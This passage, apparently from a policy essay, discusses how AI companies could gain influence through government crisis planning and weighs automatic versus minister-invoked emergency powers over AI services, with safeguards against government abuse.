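Crisis planning may also give AI companies more influence. They would learn the government's plans, supply many of its advisers and perhaps help decide what counts as an emergency. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details of one process between the White House and AI companies remain confidential. Publishing advisers' interests and the general terms of such agreements would help limit the companies' influence, as would paying for enough government testers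 to challenge them. The companies would still have some influence because they would know their own systems best.

The most serious danger is that a government will abuse its emergency powers. Chatham House wants powers to demand data and temporarily restrict AI services that would start automatically under preset conditions. Its safeguards are judicial limits, public scrutiny and strict transparency. Automatic triggers could prevent delay, but officials may argue over whether the conditions have been met, as players did in the Berlin games. A false alarm could also give a government sweeping powers that nobody had decided to use. It would be safer for a named minister to invoke the powers, which would soon expire unless the legislature voted to extend them. Even that may not be enough if the emergency is an attempt by members of the government to use AI to seize power, so courts and legislators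 need technical advisers who do not report to the executive.
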